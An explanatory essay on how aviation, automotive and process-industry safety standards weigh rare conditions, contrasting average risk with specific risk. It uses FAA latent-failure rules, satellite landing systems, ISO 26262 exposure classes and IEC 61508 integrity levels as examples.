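The FAA's general rule for data like these is that if the result depends on a figure the manufacturer can't validate, the manufacturer should build extra caution into the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion holds across the whole range of uncertainty. For the stall-warning system that is out of action on one flight in 100,000, the conclusion would not hold across that range. For a new kind of system, the manufacturer can start with cautious assumptions and relax them later, for instance by checking the system less often once service data support it.

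Sometimes the FAA does not try to estimate exposure. A single brake failure can happen on so many runways and in so many circumstances that the agency considers its frequency and outcome impossible to determine in any structured way. Its braking rule instead limits the effect of any single failure, which may not more than double the aircraft's stopping distance under braking.

### Reasons for the rules

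The FAA says the floor on protective systems is meant to ensure adequate reliability and development assurance. The development assurance required depends on how severe a failure is judged to be. If a manufacturer could use the rarity of fires to grade the loss of protection as minor, it could also do much less to find mistakes in the system.

The FAA is also explicit about flight-control jams, in which an obstruction holds a control surface or a pilot's control in one position. In a comment on the 2022 proposal, Airbus asked the FAA to excuse jams during take-off because take-off is short. The FAA refused, partly because designers have practical ways to deal with such jams. De Havilland, another manufacturer, described an existing practice of counting how short take-off is when calculating the probability of certain jams. The FAA replied that manufacturers may not count how short take-off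 is, or how improbable the jam is, for any jam that its rule covers.

Yet the FAA does excuse jams just before touchdown, provided that the manufacturer has reduced the risk as far as practical. It reasons that the danger is brief and that manufacturers have no practical way to show that the aircraft would survive. Take-off is also brief, so the two cases differ in whether designers can do something about the problem. The agency first proposed to excuse jams before touchdown only if they were extremely improbable, but it dropped this numerical test after manufacturers objected.

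Refusing credit for low probability can weaken a manufacturer's incentive to make a part more reliable, since it has to assume that the part will fail anyway. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association raised this concern about a neighbouring rule, on failures that could make an aircraft's structure vibrate dangerously. It argued that excusing extremely improbable combinations of failures would encourage more reliable designs. The FAA kept the requirement to consider the listed failures whatever their probability, and noted that this was already industry practice. Such a rule still protects the aircraft when the reliability estimate is wrong.

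The FAA doesn't explain in paragraph 7.8 why fog and ordinary icing count as certain, but the reason may be that airlines fly into them on purpose. For example, an airline buys an aircraft with automatic landing so that it can keep flying in fog. Designing for a condition isn't enough to make it count as certain, because manufacturers also design aircraft to withstand a limit gust, which counts as 1 in 100,000 and which airlines don't plan to meet. Airlines' intentions explain the treatment of large-drop icing less well, because a manufacturer can certify an aircraft to fly in it.

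Exposure also varies between airlines. Suppose that one landing in 10,000 across the world fleet is in thick fog, but one in 100 for an airline based at a foggy airport. If the manufacturer could count fog's rarity in full, it could sell an aircraft that crashes once in 100,000 foggy landings. The fleet would average one fog crash in a billion landings, but the airline at the foggy airport would average one in 10 million. If the manufacturer must instead assign fog a probability of 1, it has to make the aircraft safe enough for that airline too, and the certifier doesn't need to predict who will buy it. The calculation is still formally an average, but it limits the risk in fog. This approach is taken further in satellite navigation, where the worst conditions are analysed separately.

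## Should risk be averaged or limited in each condition?

Aviation engineers distinguish average risk from specific risk. Average risk is the overall failure rate, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. Specific risk is a conditional failure rate, the chance of a dangerous failure when a particular condition is present. In the earlier fog example, the average risk was 1 in a billion per landing and the specific risk in fog was 1 in 100,000. A certifier can limit either or both.

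If the specific risk is below a limit in every condition, the average must be below it too. The reverse doesn't hold, as the fog example shows.

### What counts as specific risk

Pullen, Walter and Enge, who worked on satellite navigation at Stanford University, wrote in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* (2011) that they knew of no single definition of specific risk in aviation safety, and that people in the field seemed to interpret the term inconsistently. They therefore defined it themselves as the probability of unsafe conditions, assuming that each credible event that someone *could* know about happens with a probability of 1. The analyst makes this assumption for one risk at a time.

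The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC), through which manufacturers, pilots and others advise the FAA, has a broader definition in its *Transport Airplane and Engine (TAE) Issues Area Meeting Minutes* (2008). One of its working groups defined specific risk as "the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition". On this definition, specific risk can be the conditional failure rate in any condition, including a landing in clear weather, where it can be lower than the average. Pullen and colleagues use only the highest such rate among the conditions that someone could detect.

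Much depends on what "could know" means. The satellites an aircraft is using can be known from its navigation computer, but the electronic noise in its receiver can't be known because it is random. Signal delays in the upper atmosphere fall somewhere in between, because nobody on board knows them but better instruments on the ground might reveal them. An average-risk analysis treats these delays as random, while a specific-risk analysis sets them to their worst credible value.

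Without some restriction of this kind, specific risk would be useless as a standard. A certifier could keep dividing flights into narrower groups until one contained only the flights that crash, and the specific risk in that group would be 1. So anyone who wants to limit risk in each condition also has to decide which conditions count.

### How the FAA came to limit hidden faults

In 1993, the FAA first asked its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee for guidance on specific risk. In 1998, a working group recommended guidance based on average risk, although it hadn't settled the question. EASA adopted that guidance in 2003, while the FAA was drafting another version that covered specific risk. Separate rules and policies for thrust reversers, fuel tanks, engines and flight controls took still other approaches, so a manufacturer could face different standards for different parts of one aircraft.

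In its 2006 task notice, *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area*, the FAA asked the committee (ARAC) to define specific risk and determine whether the standards needed to be more consistent. The new working group concentrated on what it called specific risks of concern, which arise when an aircraft is one failure away from a catastrophe, or when the risk on a given flight is above the usual average limit for hazardous or catastrophic failures.

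Some manufacturers were wary. At a meeting in May 2008, a Boeing representative asked whether consistency would mean applying the most conservative method in use to every system. The working group's co-chair, from Airbus, said it would not. A GE Aviation representative doubted that the group had reached a consensus, but ARAC's members then accepted the group's report without dissent. The group made its final recommendations in May 2010. EASA adopted them in January 2020, and the FAA followed in August 2024.

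The FAA said it made the change because its existing regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. Such an aircraft could have a low average risk because the latent failure was rare, even though flights with it had lost their backup.

### One hidden fault plus one more failure

The 2024 rule covers catastrophes that need only two failures, at least one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. A hidden fault is a condition of the aircraft rather than the weather, but the arithmetic is the same. The exposure is the probability that the hidden fault is present, and the conditional failure rate is the rate of the second failure.

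Before calculating anything, the manufacturer must show that it would be impractical to design the problem out, for instance by adding a monitor that reveals the fault or another backup. If the problem remains, FAA guidance sets three limits:

- Once the hidden fault is present, the failures that would then be catastrophic must together occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.
- The probability that the hidden fault is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000.
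- The combination must still meet the usual limit of about one in a billion per flight hour.

A design that only just meets the first two limits fails the third, because 1 in 100,000 times 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100 million, so the manufacturer has to do better on at least one of the first two. The second and third rows of this table are the FAA's examples, and the others are added for comparison.

| Probability that the hidden fault is present | Rate of the second failure per flight hour | Combined rate per flight hour | Result |
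|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | Fails on the combined rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | Passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | Passes |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | Fails, because the second failure is too frequent |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion | Fails, because the hidden fault is too common |

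The last two designs would pass if the FAA limited only average risk. But the rule still allows a much higher risk when the condition is rare. Passengers on an aircraft with the hidden fault may face a risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour, which is 10,000 times the limit on average risk. The manufacturer can justify a higher risk by showing that the hidden fault is rare, but showing that it is rarer than 1 in 10,000 doesn't raise the permitted risk any further.

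### Two pairs of failures that the FAA rejects

An appendix to the FAA's guidance applies the rule to an imaginary system on an aircraft that makes 2.5-hour flights. It lists seven "cut sets", each a smallest group of failures that would cause the catastrophe. The printed table needs some care. It gives two failure rates as 1 × 10⁶ where it must mean 1 × 10⁻⁶, and it compares some probabilities per flight with a limit per flight hour. Here are the first two cut sets, recalculated:

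| | Cut set 1 | Cut set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the hidden fault per flight hour | 4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Exposure time | 1,000 hours | 10 hours |
| Probability that the hidden fault is present | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rate of the second failure per flight hour | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Probability of the second failure per flight | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Probability of both per flight | 1 in a billion | 0.5 in a billion |
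| Probability of both per flight hour | 0.4 in a billion | 0.2 in a billion |

Both pairs are well within the limit on average risk, but the FAA rejects both. In cut set 1, the hidden fault is four times as likely as the rule allows. The calculation uses the probability just before a check, when it is highest, but even the average between checks is twice the limit. In cut set 2, the second failure happens twice as often as the rule allows.

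The two cut sets also need different remedies. Checking for the hidden fault every 250 hours would bring cut set 1 within the rule. In cut set 2, checking every five hours would halve the combined probability but would not change the rate of the second failure, and that rate broke the rule. The manufacturer would need a more reliable part or a check before every flight. The rule would no longer apply with the preflight check, because the fault could not stay hidden for more than one flight.

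Cut set 3 pairs the hidden fault from cut set 2 with a different second failure, which occurs once in 100,000 hours. Cut set 3 would pass on its own, but an aircraft with that hidden fault is vulnerable to both second failures, so the FAA adds their rates and gets a total over the limit. The correct total is 3 in 100,000 per flight hour. The printed table lists 7.5 in 100,000 because its figures are summed per 2.5-hour flight but labeled as hourly.

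The seven combined probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight. Dividing by the flight length of 2.5 hours gives 0.89 in a billion per flight hour, so the system as a whole meets the limit on average risk, which is set per flight hour. Comparing the per-flight total with that limit would wrongly suggest that the risk is more than twice what is allowed. The system still fails the rule on latent failures.

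### Average and limiting cases in automatic landing

EASA's all-weather rules apply a similar pair of limits to automatic landing. The manufacturer has to show that the aircraft will seldom touch down too early, too far to one side or too hard when wind and other variables vary as they would in service. The manufacturer must also examine limiting cases, in which one variable stays at its most adverse value while the others vary as before. These cases have looser limits.

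Suppose a rule allows an aircraft to touch down too far to one side on one landing in a million on average, and on 1 in 100,000 in the strongest permitted crosswind. If crosswinds that strong occur on 1 landing in 100, the average alone would allow 1 bad landing in 10,000 in those winds. The separate crosswind limit reduces that to 1 in 100,000, which is still ten times the average allowed across all landings.

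### A 40-metre error in satellite navigation

In satellite navigation, the worst case can determine most of the design. A ground-based augmentation system (GBAS) helps aircraft land using signals from GPS and similar satellites. Receivers at known positions near the runway measure signal errors, and a transmitter sends corrections to approaching aircraft. Each aircraft then calculates a protection level, a bound that its position error should exceed only about once in 10 million approaches. If the protection level is larger than a fixed alert limit, the crew can't use the system for that approach.

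The corrections work only if the aircraft and the ground station have nearly the same errors. The ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, delays satellite signals, and occasionally the delay changes sharply over a short distance. In an example from ICAO's *GBAS safety assessment guidance related to anomalous ionospheric conditions* (2023), the delay changes by 425 millimetres per kilometre and the aircraft is 6 kilometres from the station. The resulting error in the measured distance to a satellite is about 8.5 metres. The 6-kilometre separation accounts for about 2.6 metres of this. The rest arises because the receiver smooths its measurements over time, and so carries forward some of the error from when the aircraft was farther away.

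Errors of this kind on several satellites can add up to a much larger error in position. Pullen and colleagues discuss a combination of circumstances that would cause a 40-metre position error, which they judge almost certainly rarer than one in 10 billion approaches. This kind of GBAS is allowed, in total, 2 undetected dangerous errors in 10 million approaches, a rate 2,000 times as high. The 40-metre error would therefore add very little to the risk in an average-risk calculation.

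A specific-risk analysis assumes the severe ionospheric disturbance is present and takes its worst form. Ground monitors might not detect it in time, so the station has to guard against it constantly. The station calculates the largest error the disturbance could cause for every set of satellites an aircraft might be using. If the error could exceed 28 metres at the height where the pilots decide whether to land, the station exaggerates the uncertainty it broadcasts. The aircraft's protection level then rises above the 10-metre alert limit, and the crew can't use that set of satellites for the approach. In a simulation for Newark Airport, the station had to at least double one of its uncertainty figures most of the time.

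### How cautious are the protection levels?

Pullen and colleagues tested how cautious this kind of analysis is, using data from the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which provides corrections across North America instead of at a single airport. Reference stations at surveyed positions calculated their locations from WAAS once a second, so the errors were known exactly. For each three-month period from January 2004 to September 2010, the engineers compared the largest error with the protection level at the same station and moment.

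The stations had collected about 4.25 billion measurements. Measurements a second apart are nearly the same, so the engineers estimated that a new independent sample came only every 30 to 150 seconds, which leaves between 28 million and 140 million samples. If the protection levels were exact one-in-10-million bounds, errors should have exceeded them in roughly 3 to 14 of those samples. Instead, the protection level was on average 5.38 times the largest vertical error and 5.21 times the largest horizontal error.

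They concluded that boats, trains and road vehicles could use protection levels two to five times smaller. For a boat entering a marina, the horizontal protection level might fall from 18 metres to 7.

This is good evidence that the protection levels are far above ordinary errors, but weaker evidence about extreme errors. A severe ionospheric storm affects many stations at once, so their measurements during the storm are not independent tests of how the system copes with storms. Solar activity also follows a cycle of about 11 years, and the data cover less than seven. ICAO warns that data from quiet periods can make the ionosphere look calmer than it is. The engineers also left out one 12-metre error in Cleveland when they chose how far to reduce the horizontal bound, because they believed it was spurious. They may well have been right, but the omission matters because the case for a smaller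 bound depends on a handful of extreme values. They described their projections as preliminary and called for a full analysis.

The downside of caution is easier to measure. In one of their examples, the satellites are placed well enough to give a usable bound about 98.5% of the time. Dividing the horizontal protection level by 2.5 raises this to more than 99.9%, which reduces the time without a usable bound from about 130 hours a year to less than 9.

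Assuming the worst case reduces availability much more near the equator, where "plasma bubbles", regions of depleted ionosphere, produce very steep changes in delay. According to *Real-Time Ionospheric Threat Adaptation to Increase CAT-I GBAS Availability in Equatorial Regions* (2026), a station in Rio de Janeiro that always assumes the worst case would be available only about 58.3% of the time. Accounting for how often extreme plasma bubbles occur raises this to 89.6%, which is still below the required 99%.

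### Fairness to the people exposed

One argument for limiting risk in each condition is that a low average doesn't help people who are in a dangerous condition, such as a foggy approach. In the FAA's second cut set, for example, passengers on an aircraft with the hidden fault face a risk of 1 in 50,000 per flight hour.

Someone who favours averaging can reply that no passenger knows which aircraft has the fault. Before boarding, everyone has the same small chance of being on the faulty aircraft and of a second failure, so each person's risk is the average risk. If a limit on specific risk diverts money from a change that would lower the average further, every passenger is worse off, judged by what they know when they buy a ticket.

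This reply seems right for a hidden fault that could develop on any aircraft, but not when the same people are exposed repeatedly, as in the driverless-train example. Plasma bubbles occur mainly near the magnetic equator, after sunset and in years of high solar activity, so people who regularly land in Rio in the evening would encounter them far more often than people who land in Newark.

But the protection also means that the passengers in Rio lose the landing system for two-fifths of the time. Treating them fairly means considering both their risk and what they give up to reduce it. Fairness is a reason to cap the risk that anyone faces, but it doesn't require every condition to be equally safe. The cap can be well above the limit on the average risk, as it is in the FAA's rule on latent failures.

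### Dangers that someone could have detected

If a cheap sensor would reveal a hidden fault, a manufacturer that leaves it out lets some people fly on an aircraft that the airline would have grounded had it known about the fault. This seems worse than exposing them to a danger that nobody could have found. The FAA's rule reflects this difference by requiring manufacturers to eliminate hidden faults where practical before relying on probabilities.

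The case for limiting risk in each condition is strongest when the airline already knows about the fault. Regulators let airlines fly with certain equipment out of order, following an approved list. A fleet-wide average has little bearing on whether to send out a particular aircraft with a known broken part. ARAC notes that policy on these lists prohibits dispatch when a single further failure would be catastrophic.

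Pullen and colleagues argue that averaging also gives a manufacturer a reason to look for hidden dangers. It can calculate the average risk with and without a sensor, and the difference is the sensor's benefit. In cut set 2, a perfect sensor would prevent one catastrophe per 2 billion flights. If a fleet makes 10 million flights in its lifetime, the sensor has about a 0.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, which the manufacturer can weigh against its price and false alarms. In their view, specific risk severely penalises leaving out any sensor that might be informative, even though each extra sensor brings less benefit than the last.

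That is a fair objection to a rule that treats every detectable danger as certain. It is weaker against the FAA's rule, because the word "practical" allows for cost and complexity. Calculating a sensor's worth also depends on having the right probability for the hidden fault. If the estimate is 100 times too low, the sensor is worth 100 times as much as the manufacturer thinks.

### Exposure figures that may be wrong

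An error in the exposure figure makes the calculated average wrong by the same factor. Suppose a manufacturer estimates that a hidden fault is present on one flight in 10 million, and so accepts a second failure that happens once in 100 hours. The calculated average is one in a billion per hour. If maintenance crews have been skipping the check for the fault and it is actually present on one flight in 1,000, the true average is one in 100,000 per hour.

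With the FAA's limit of 1 in 100,000 on the second failure, the same mistake would produce an average of 1 in 100 million. Even if every aircraft in the fleet had the hidden fault, the rate could not rise above 1 in 100,000. The limit in each condition protects against a bad estimate of how often the condition occurs. This is probably the best practical argument for such a limit, since the accepted exposure figures in aviation sometimes differ by factors of a thousand or more.

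But limits on specific risk also depend on uncertain figures. To protect against the worst ionospheric conditions, engineers have to set a bound on how severe those conditions can get. They base it on the steepest changes in delay measured in the region, but a steeper one may still occur. ICAO points out that bounds set too low leave aircraft unprotected, while bounds set too high can make the system unavailable.

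Rarity also affects the calculation when engineers decide which events are credible. In the GBAS analysis, an event counts as credible if its estimated probability exceeds its share of the total risk allowance. The full worst-case treatment applies to an event just above that threshold but not to one just below it, so an analyst who underestimates an event's probability can leave it out altogether.

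Limiting risk in each condition is most useful when the condition has a clear worst case. For a hidden fault, the worst case is that the fault exists, and engineers can test the aircraft with the fault present. The steepness of an ionospheric disturbance has no obvious maximum, so engineers still have to estimate the worst case from rare events.

### Comparing one risk with another

Pullen and colleagues argue for averaging mainly because it separates the size of a risk from how much people dislike it. An analyst first estimates how likely an accident is, and then an airline, a railway or a harbour authority decides how cautious to be. The result of a specific-risk analysis already includes aviation's level of caution, which a harbour authority with different priorities can't remove.

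Mixing the two can also lead to poor choices. Suppose a manufacturer can fix only one of two faults. The first causes a crash once in 100,000 foggy landings, and one landing in 10,000 is foggy, so it causes one crash in a billion landings overall. The second causes five crashes in a billion landings, whatever the weather. The first fault is 2,000 times as likely to cause a crash in fog, but fixing the second would prevent five times as many crashes overall.

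This is a strong argument for calculating the average, but not for limiting *only* the average. A certifier can use average risk to decide which fault to fix first and still cap the risk in fog. The FAA does both for latent failures, and regulators of nuclear plants and space launches also use caps alongside averages. The comparison also depends on an accurate estimate of how often fog occurs. If fog is actually present on one landing in 1,000, the first fault causes ten crashes in a billion landings and is the one to fix first.

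### Effort spent on unlikely cases

Pullen and colleagues complain that worst-case analysis puts a great deal of development and testing into a handful of peculiar situations, while engineers neglect threats that are easier to foresee but seem extremely improbable. Their example is several pieces of equipment failing at once. Engineers may dismiss this threat by assuming the failures are independent, even though ground receivers of the same design can share a weakness.

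In an invented example, each of two receivers fails once in 10,000 approaches. If the failures are independent, both receivers fail together once in 100 million approaches. If one failure in ten instead comes from a design flaw that disables both, they fail together about once in 100,000 approaches. If the double failure goes unnoticed, that rate is 50 times the entire GBAS allowance for undetected dangerous errors. By comparison, the 40-metre error uses less than a two-thousandth of the allowance.

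An analyst who averages risk can wrongly assume independence, just as one who limits specific risk can, and may be more exposed to this mistake because averaging involves multiplying many probabilities together. The example does show that an organisation with limited time can protect passengers badly by following a rule too closely. Averaging would help it see where its time is going, provided that the probabilities are roughly right.

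Pullen and colleagues also criticise these analyses for treating an error just above the alert limit as if it were as dangerous as one ten times larger. The worst case then tends to be an error just over the limit, because small errors are the hardest for monitors to detect. As a result, engineers may put most of their effort into errors that would do the least harm. A better measure of severity would fix some of this without changing how the analysis treats rare conditions.

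### When caution takes a system out of use

A system that is often unavailable can make flying more dangerous, depending on what crews use instead. Suppose a landing system designed to an average-risk standard would cause one fatal accident in 100 million approaches. A worst-case design would cause only one in a billion when in use, but would be unavailable on 40% of approaches. If crews fall back on a method that causes one fatal accident in a million approaches, the overall rate is about 4 in 10 million, 40 times the rate of the average-risk design. If the fallback is as safe as the worst-case design, the overall rate stays at one in a billion, a tenth of the rate of the average-risk design.

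Pullen and colleagues say that availability matters for safety only to the extent that losing the system creates a safety problem. Many airports have an instrument landing system, an older radio aid that pilots have relied on for more than 50 years. Where one is working, losing GBAS mostly raises costs and reduces runway capacity. The safety argument for availability is much stronger for a remote airport with no other precise guidance, or for a boat that would otherwise enter a harbour without a guaranteed position.

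Detecting when bad conditions are present can sometimes make a system available more often without adding risk in those conditions. *Real-Time Ionospheric Threat Adaptation* proposes using a network of monitoring stations around an airport to observe the ionosphere. The GBAS station would assume the steepest change in delay that could be present without the network having detected it, rather than always assuming the steepest on record. Using simulations and data from a network in Brazil, the study found that this significantly increased availability. The station would still assume a worst case, but a milder one on calm days. The safety of the approach would depend on how well the network detects disturbances, so engineers would have to establish how large a disturbance it could miss.

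## How do cars, process plants, reactors and rockets count exposure?

Carmakers apply looser safety requirements, in steps, to rarer driving situations. For faults in a car's electronics and software, they follow ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under the part that covers hazard analysis, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a manufacturer puts each dangerous driving situation into a class by how common it is, and the class affects how strict the requirements are. ISO still lists the 2018 edition as published but plans to revise it.

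### Severity, exposure and controllability

A manufacturer starts from a malfunction, such as a power-steering motor that turns the front wheels when the driver hasn't moved the steering wheel. It then lists the driving situations in which the malfunction would be dangerous and grades each one on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that people may not survive.
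- Exposure runs from E1, a situation with a very low probability, to E4, one with a high probability.
- Controllability runs from C1, where more than 99% of average drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

Each scale also has a zero class, such as the one for malfunctions that injure nobody. If any of the three grades is zero, the manufacturer can end the assessment there. Otherwise, it looks up the combination in a table. Most combinations give an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (the least demanding) to D (the most). Others get the label QM, for quality management, meaning that the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

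ISO lists all 36 combinations without giving a formula, but the result depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. According to ISO, each step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a factor of ten in probability, so adding the class numbers is a crude way of multiplying the probabilities.

Under this formula, ISO can give a rare danger the same level as a constant one. If a possibly fatal malfunction is dangerous only on snow, but few drivers could control it, it scores 3 + 2 + 3 and gets level B. So does one that is dangerous on every drive but that nearly all drivers could control, which scores 3 + 4 + 1.

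The manufacturer leaves the part's failure rate out of this grading. The integrity level determines how reliable the part must be, so exposure affects the conditional failure rate that ISO accepts.

### One hazard at every exposure level

The next table covers a hazard with the worst grades for severity (S3) and controllability (C3), as the situation in which it is dangerous gets rarer. The last column gives the limit on random hardware failures, which ISO (2018) sets in a separate part of the standard.

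| Exposure class | Share of driving time | Example of a situation | Integrity level | Hardware failures allowed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | More than 10% | Driving on a highway | D | Fewer than 1 in 100 million |
| E3 | 1% to 10% | Wet road | C | Fewer than 1 in 10 million |
| E2 | Less than 1% | Snow and ice | B | Fewer than 1 in 10 million (recommended) |
| E1 | No figure given | Coasting down a mountain pass with the engine off | A | No limit |
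| E0 | "Incredible" | An aeroplane landing on the highway | None | No limit |

Under full discounting, the limit would loosen tenfold at each step, to 1 in 10 million at E3, 1 in a million at E2 and 1 in 100,000 at E1. ISO's limit is 1 in 10 million at both E3 and E2, so at E2 it is ten times stricter than full discounting. ISO sets no numerical limit at E1.

Levels B and C have the same limit on the failure rate but differ in other ways. For instance, ISO suggests a target for the share of the hardware's remaining failure rate that comes from faults that don't stay hidden. The target is 60% at B, 80% at C and 90% at D.

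The integrity level also determines which methods ISO recommends for designing and checking the system, including its software. A carmaker can therefore do less to find design mistakes when a hazard arises only in a rare situation. The FAA sets a minimum reliability for cargo fire protection partly to prevent this in aircraft.

Two rules in the standard limit the effect. If a steering fault could kill people on a dry highway as well as on snow, the manufacturer has to use the highest grade, so the steering is level D whatever its grade for snow. Manufacturers also have to grade the system without counting its safety mechanisms, so they can't call a malfunction controllable on the grounds that a planned monitor will catch it.

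Cars have no equivalent of the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures. Even at level D, ISO accepts a single fault that violates a safety goal if the manufacturer has taken special measures against it, such as an over-strength part, or can argue from conservative data that the fault is rare enough.

ISO notes that the hardware limits have no "absolute significance" and are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. A manufacturer may also derive its target from a similar design with a good record. Regulators reasoned similarly when they based the Concorde figure on the existing safety record. The limits are also loose for complicated functions. If up to ten systems could each cause the same dangerous event, each may have the full allowance of 1 in 100 million per hour, so the total can reach 1 in 10 million per hour.

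### How long or how often?

A manufacturer can measure exposure by how much driving time a situation takes up or by how often it occurs, and the two measures can give very different ratings. Reversing is E2 by duration because it takes up less than 1% of driving time, but E4 by frequency because drivers do it on almost every trip. If a hazard is uncontrollable and possibly fatal, an E2 rating puts it at level B and an E4 rating puts it at level D.

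Whether to measure exposure by duration or frequency depends on when the fault occurs. Suppose a fault can strike at any moment and makes the car surge for a second, which is dangerous only in reverse. Duration is the right measure, because the fault would have to strike during the small share of time spent reversing to cause harm. Now suppose the fault is already present, unnoticed, and makes the car surge as soon as the driver selects reverse. That will happen on the next trip, so the manufacturer should use frequency.

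ISO has a third method for devices such as airbags, which may have a hidden fault for years before anyone needs them. The manufacturer multiplies the rate at which the situation arises by the time the fault could go unnoticed, which may be the whole life of the car. If a car has a serious crash once in 200 years of use and an airbag fault could stay hidden for ten years, the result is 5%. Measuring exposure by duration alone would give a far smaller figure, because crashes take up a tiny share of driving time.

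### Why optional equipment gets no discount

Suppose one in 50 of a carmaker's customers buys an optional lane-keeping system. A fault in the system could steer the car off a highway, and the system's owners spend 30% of their driving time on highways. That exposure is rated E4, so the system needs level D. If the carmaker could multiply 30% by 1 in 50, exposure would fall to 0.6%, which is rated E2, and the system would need only level B, with a hardware limit ten times looser.

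When manufacturers estimate exposure, ISO requires them to assume that every vehicle has the equipment being assessed, and it calls the argument that only some vehicles have it "not valid". Truck makers likewise may not lower their estimate because few trucks of a certain type or configuration are on the road.

ISO doesn't explain the rule, but it makes sense because someone driving a car with the lane-keeping system faces the same danger however many other buyers chose it. The number of cars fitted with the system affects only how many people a fault will kill in total. A discount based on sales would also become wrong if the option turned out to be popular or the carmaker later made it standard.

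The exposure rating does depend on how people use the vehicle. In ISO's examples for trucks, driving on a construction site is rated E1 for long-haul trucks, E2 for delivery trucks and E4 for vehicles such as dumper trucks and concrete mixers. A company that makes braking systems for concrete mixers therefore can't lower the rating for construction sites by averaging in the hours that long-haul trucks spend on motorways.

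ISO groups car drivers more broadly, basing exposure on a representative sample of driving situations in the markets where the carmaker plans to sell. If drivers across Europe spend 0.8% of their time on snow and ice, but drivers in one northern region spend 15%, a hazard that occurs only on snow and ice is rated E2 for the whole market but would be E4 for that region. The northern drivers then get a car built to level B for a danger they meet on many winter trips. ISO notes that exposure can depend on location, so a carmaker could grade the northern market separately.

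### Weaknesses of the exposure classes

The classes are broad and have strict cutoffs. A situation that takes up 1.1% of driving time is E3 and one that takes up 0.9% is E2, so a small change in the estimate can move a hazard from level C to level B. Situations that take up 11% and 100% of driving time are both E4. E1 has no percentage, even though it is the class where the hardware limit no longer applies.

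The exposure class also depends heavily on the manufacturer's judgement. ISO asks for a recorded rationale for each class, while the FAA asks for statistically valid data or service experience to support a condition's probability. ISO tells manufacturers to choose the higher class when there is reasonable doubt, but this doesn't help if an engineer is confident in a mistaken estimate.

A manufacturer can make a common situation look rare by dividing it up, as with icing and droplet sizes in aviation. Suppose wet roads account for 8% of driving time, which is E3. An analyst could split that time by day or night, bend or straight, uphill or downhill, and full or empty car. If the 16 resulting situations are equally common, each accounts for 0.5% of driving time and is E2. The integrity level falls from C to B, although the car is just as dangerous in the wet.

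ISO requires manufacturers to ensure that the level of detail in their list of situations doesn't inappropriately lower the integrity level. It suggests grouping similar situations but doesn't define "similar". It also lets manufacturers combine several unlikely circumstances to argue that a hazard falls below E1 and needs no integrity level. One of its examples is a high-voltage system that stays live after a crash, when the car is lying partly in water and the system is partly exposed but hasn't short-circuited. Setting that case aside seems reasonable, but manufacturers could use the same kind of argument to dismiss a more plausible danger, and someone has to judge where to stop.

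A less obvious weakness is that ISO's hardware limits are hourly averages over a system's operating life. As with the altimeter in damp air, the failure rate in the dangerous condition can be much higher than the average. If wet roads make up 5% of driving and water causes nearly all of a steering controller's failures, the controller fails at about 20 times its average rate in the wet, yet it could still meet the limit for level C.

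### Dangers in a system that works as designed

Low sun can make a camera mistake a pedestrian for part of the background even when nothing in the camera is broken. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so it excludes hazards like this. Such hazards matter most for driver assistance and automated driving, where the car has to interpret what its sensors detect.

ISO deals with them in a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Developers look for "triggering conditions", circumstances in which a system without a fault behaves dangerously. They classify scenarios as hazardous or not, and as known or unknown. They address the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the system may operate, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. Finally, they must argue that the remaining risk meets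 a criterion they have justified.

Exposure matters even more here than for a broken part. If the camera misses pedestrians every time the sun is at a certain angle, the conditional failure rate is 1, and the overall rate equals the exposure. A second camera of the same design wouldn't help, because the sun would dazzle it too. The developer also can't estimate the exposure to a triggering condition that nobody has found, which is why ISO 21448 puts so much emphasis on searching for these conditions.

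### Protective systems that wait for years

Refineries and chemical plants have protective systems that may do nothing for years, such as one that closes a valve if the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each time the pressure rises that far is called a demand on the system. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electronic systems of this kind in IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO adapted for cars.

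Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain that the IEC classifies a system by how often people need it. In low-demand mode, demands occur less than once a year. In high-demand mode, they occur more often, and in continuous mode, the demand is always present as part of normal operation. For low-demand systems, the IEC limits the average probability of a dangerous failure each time there is a demand. For the others, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, gives the ranges for the four safety integrity levels (SILs) in the 2010 edition:

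| Level | Failures per demand, in low-demand mode | Failures per hour, in high-demand or continuous mode |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

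According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still the latest published, and a third should be available in early 2027.

Suppose the pressure in a tank gets too high once in ten years, and the protective system fails to close the valve on 1 demand in 1,000. The rate of accidents is

1/10 per year × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000 per year

A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 1.1 in 100 million per hour. If the pressure got too high once a year instead, the same system would allow ten times as many accidents.

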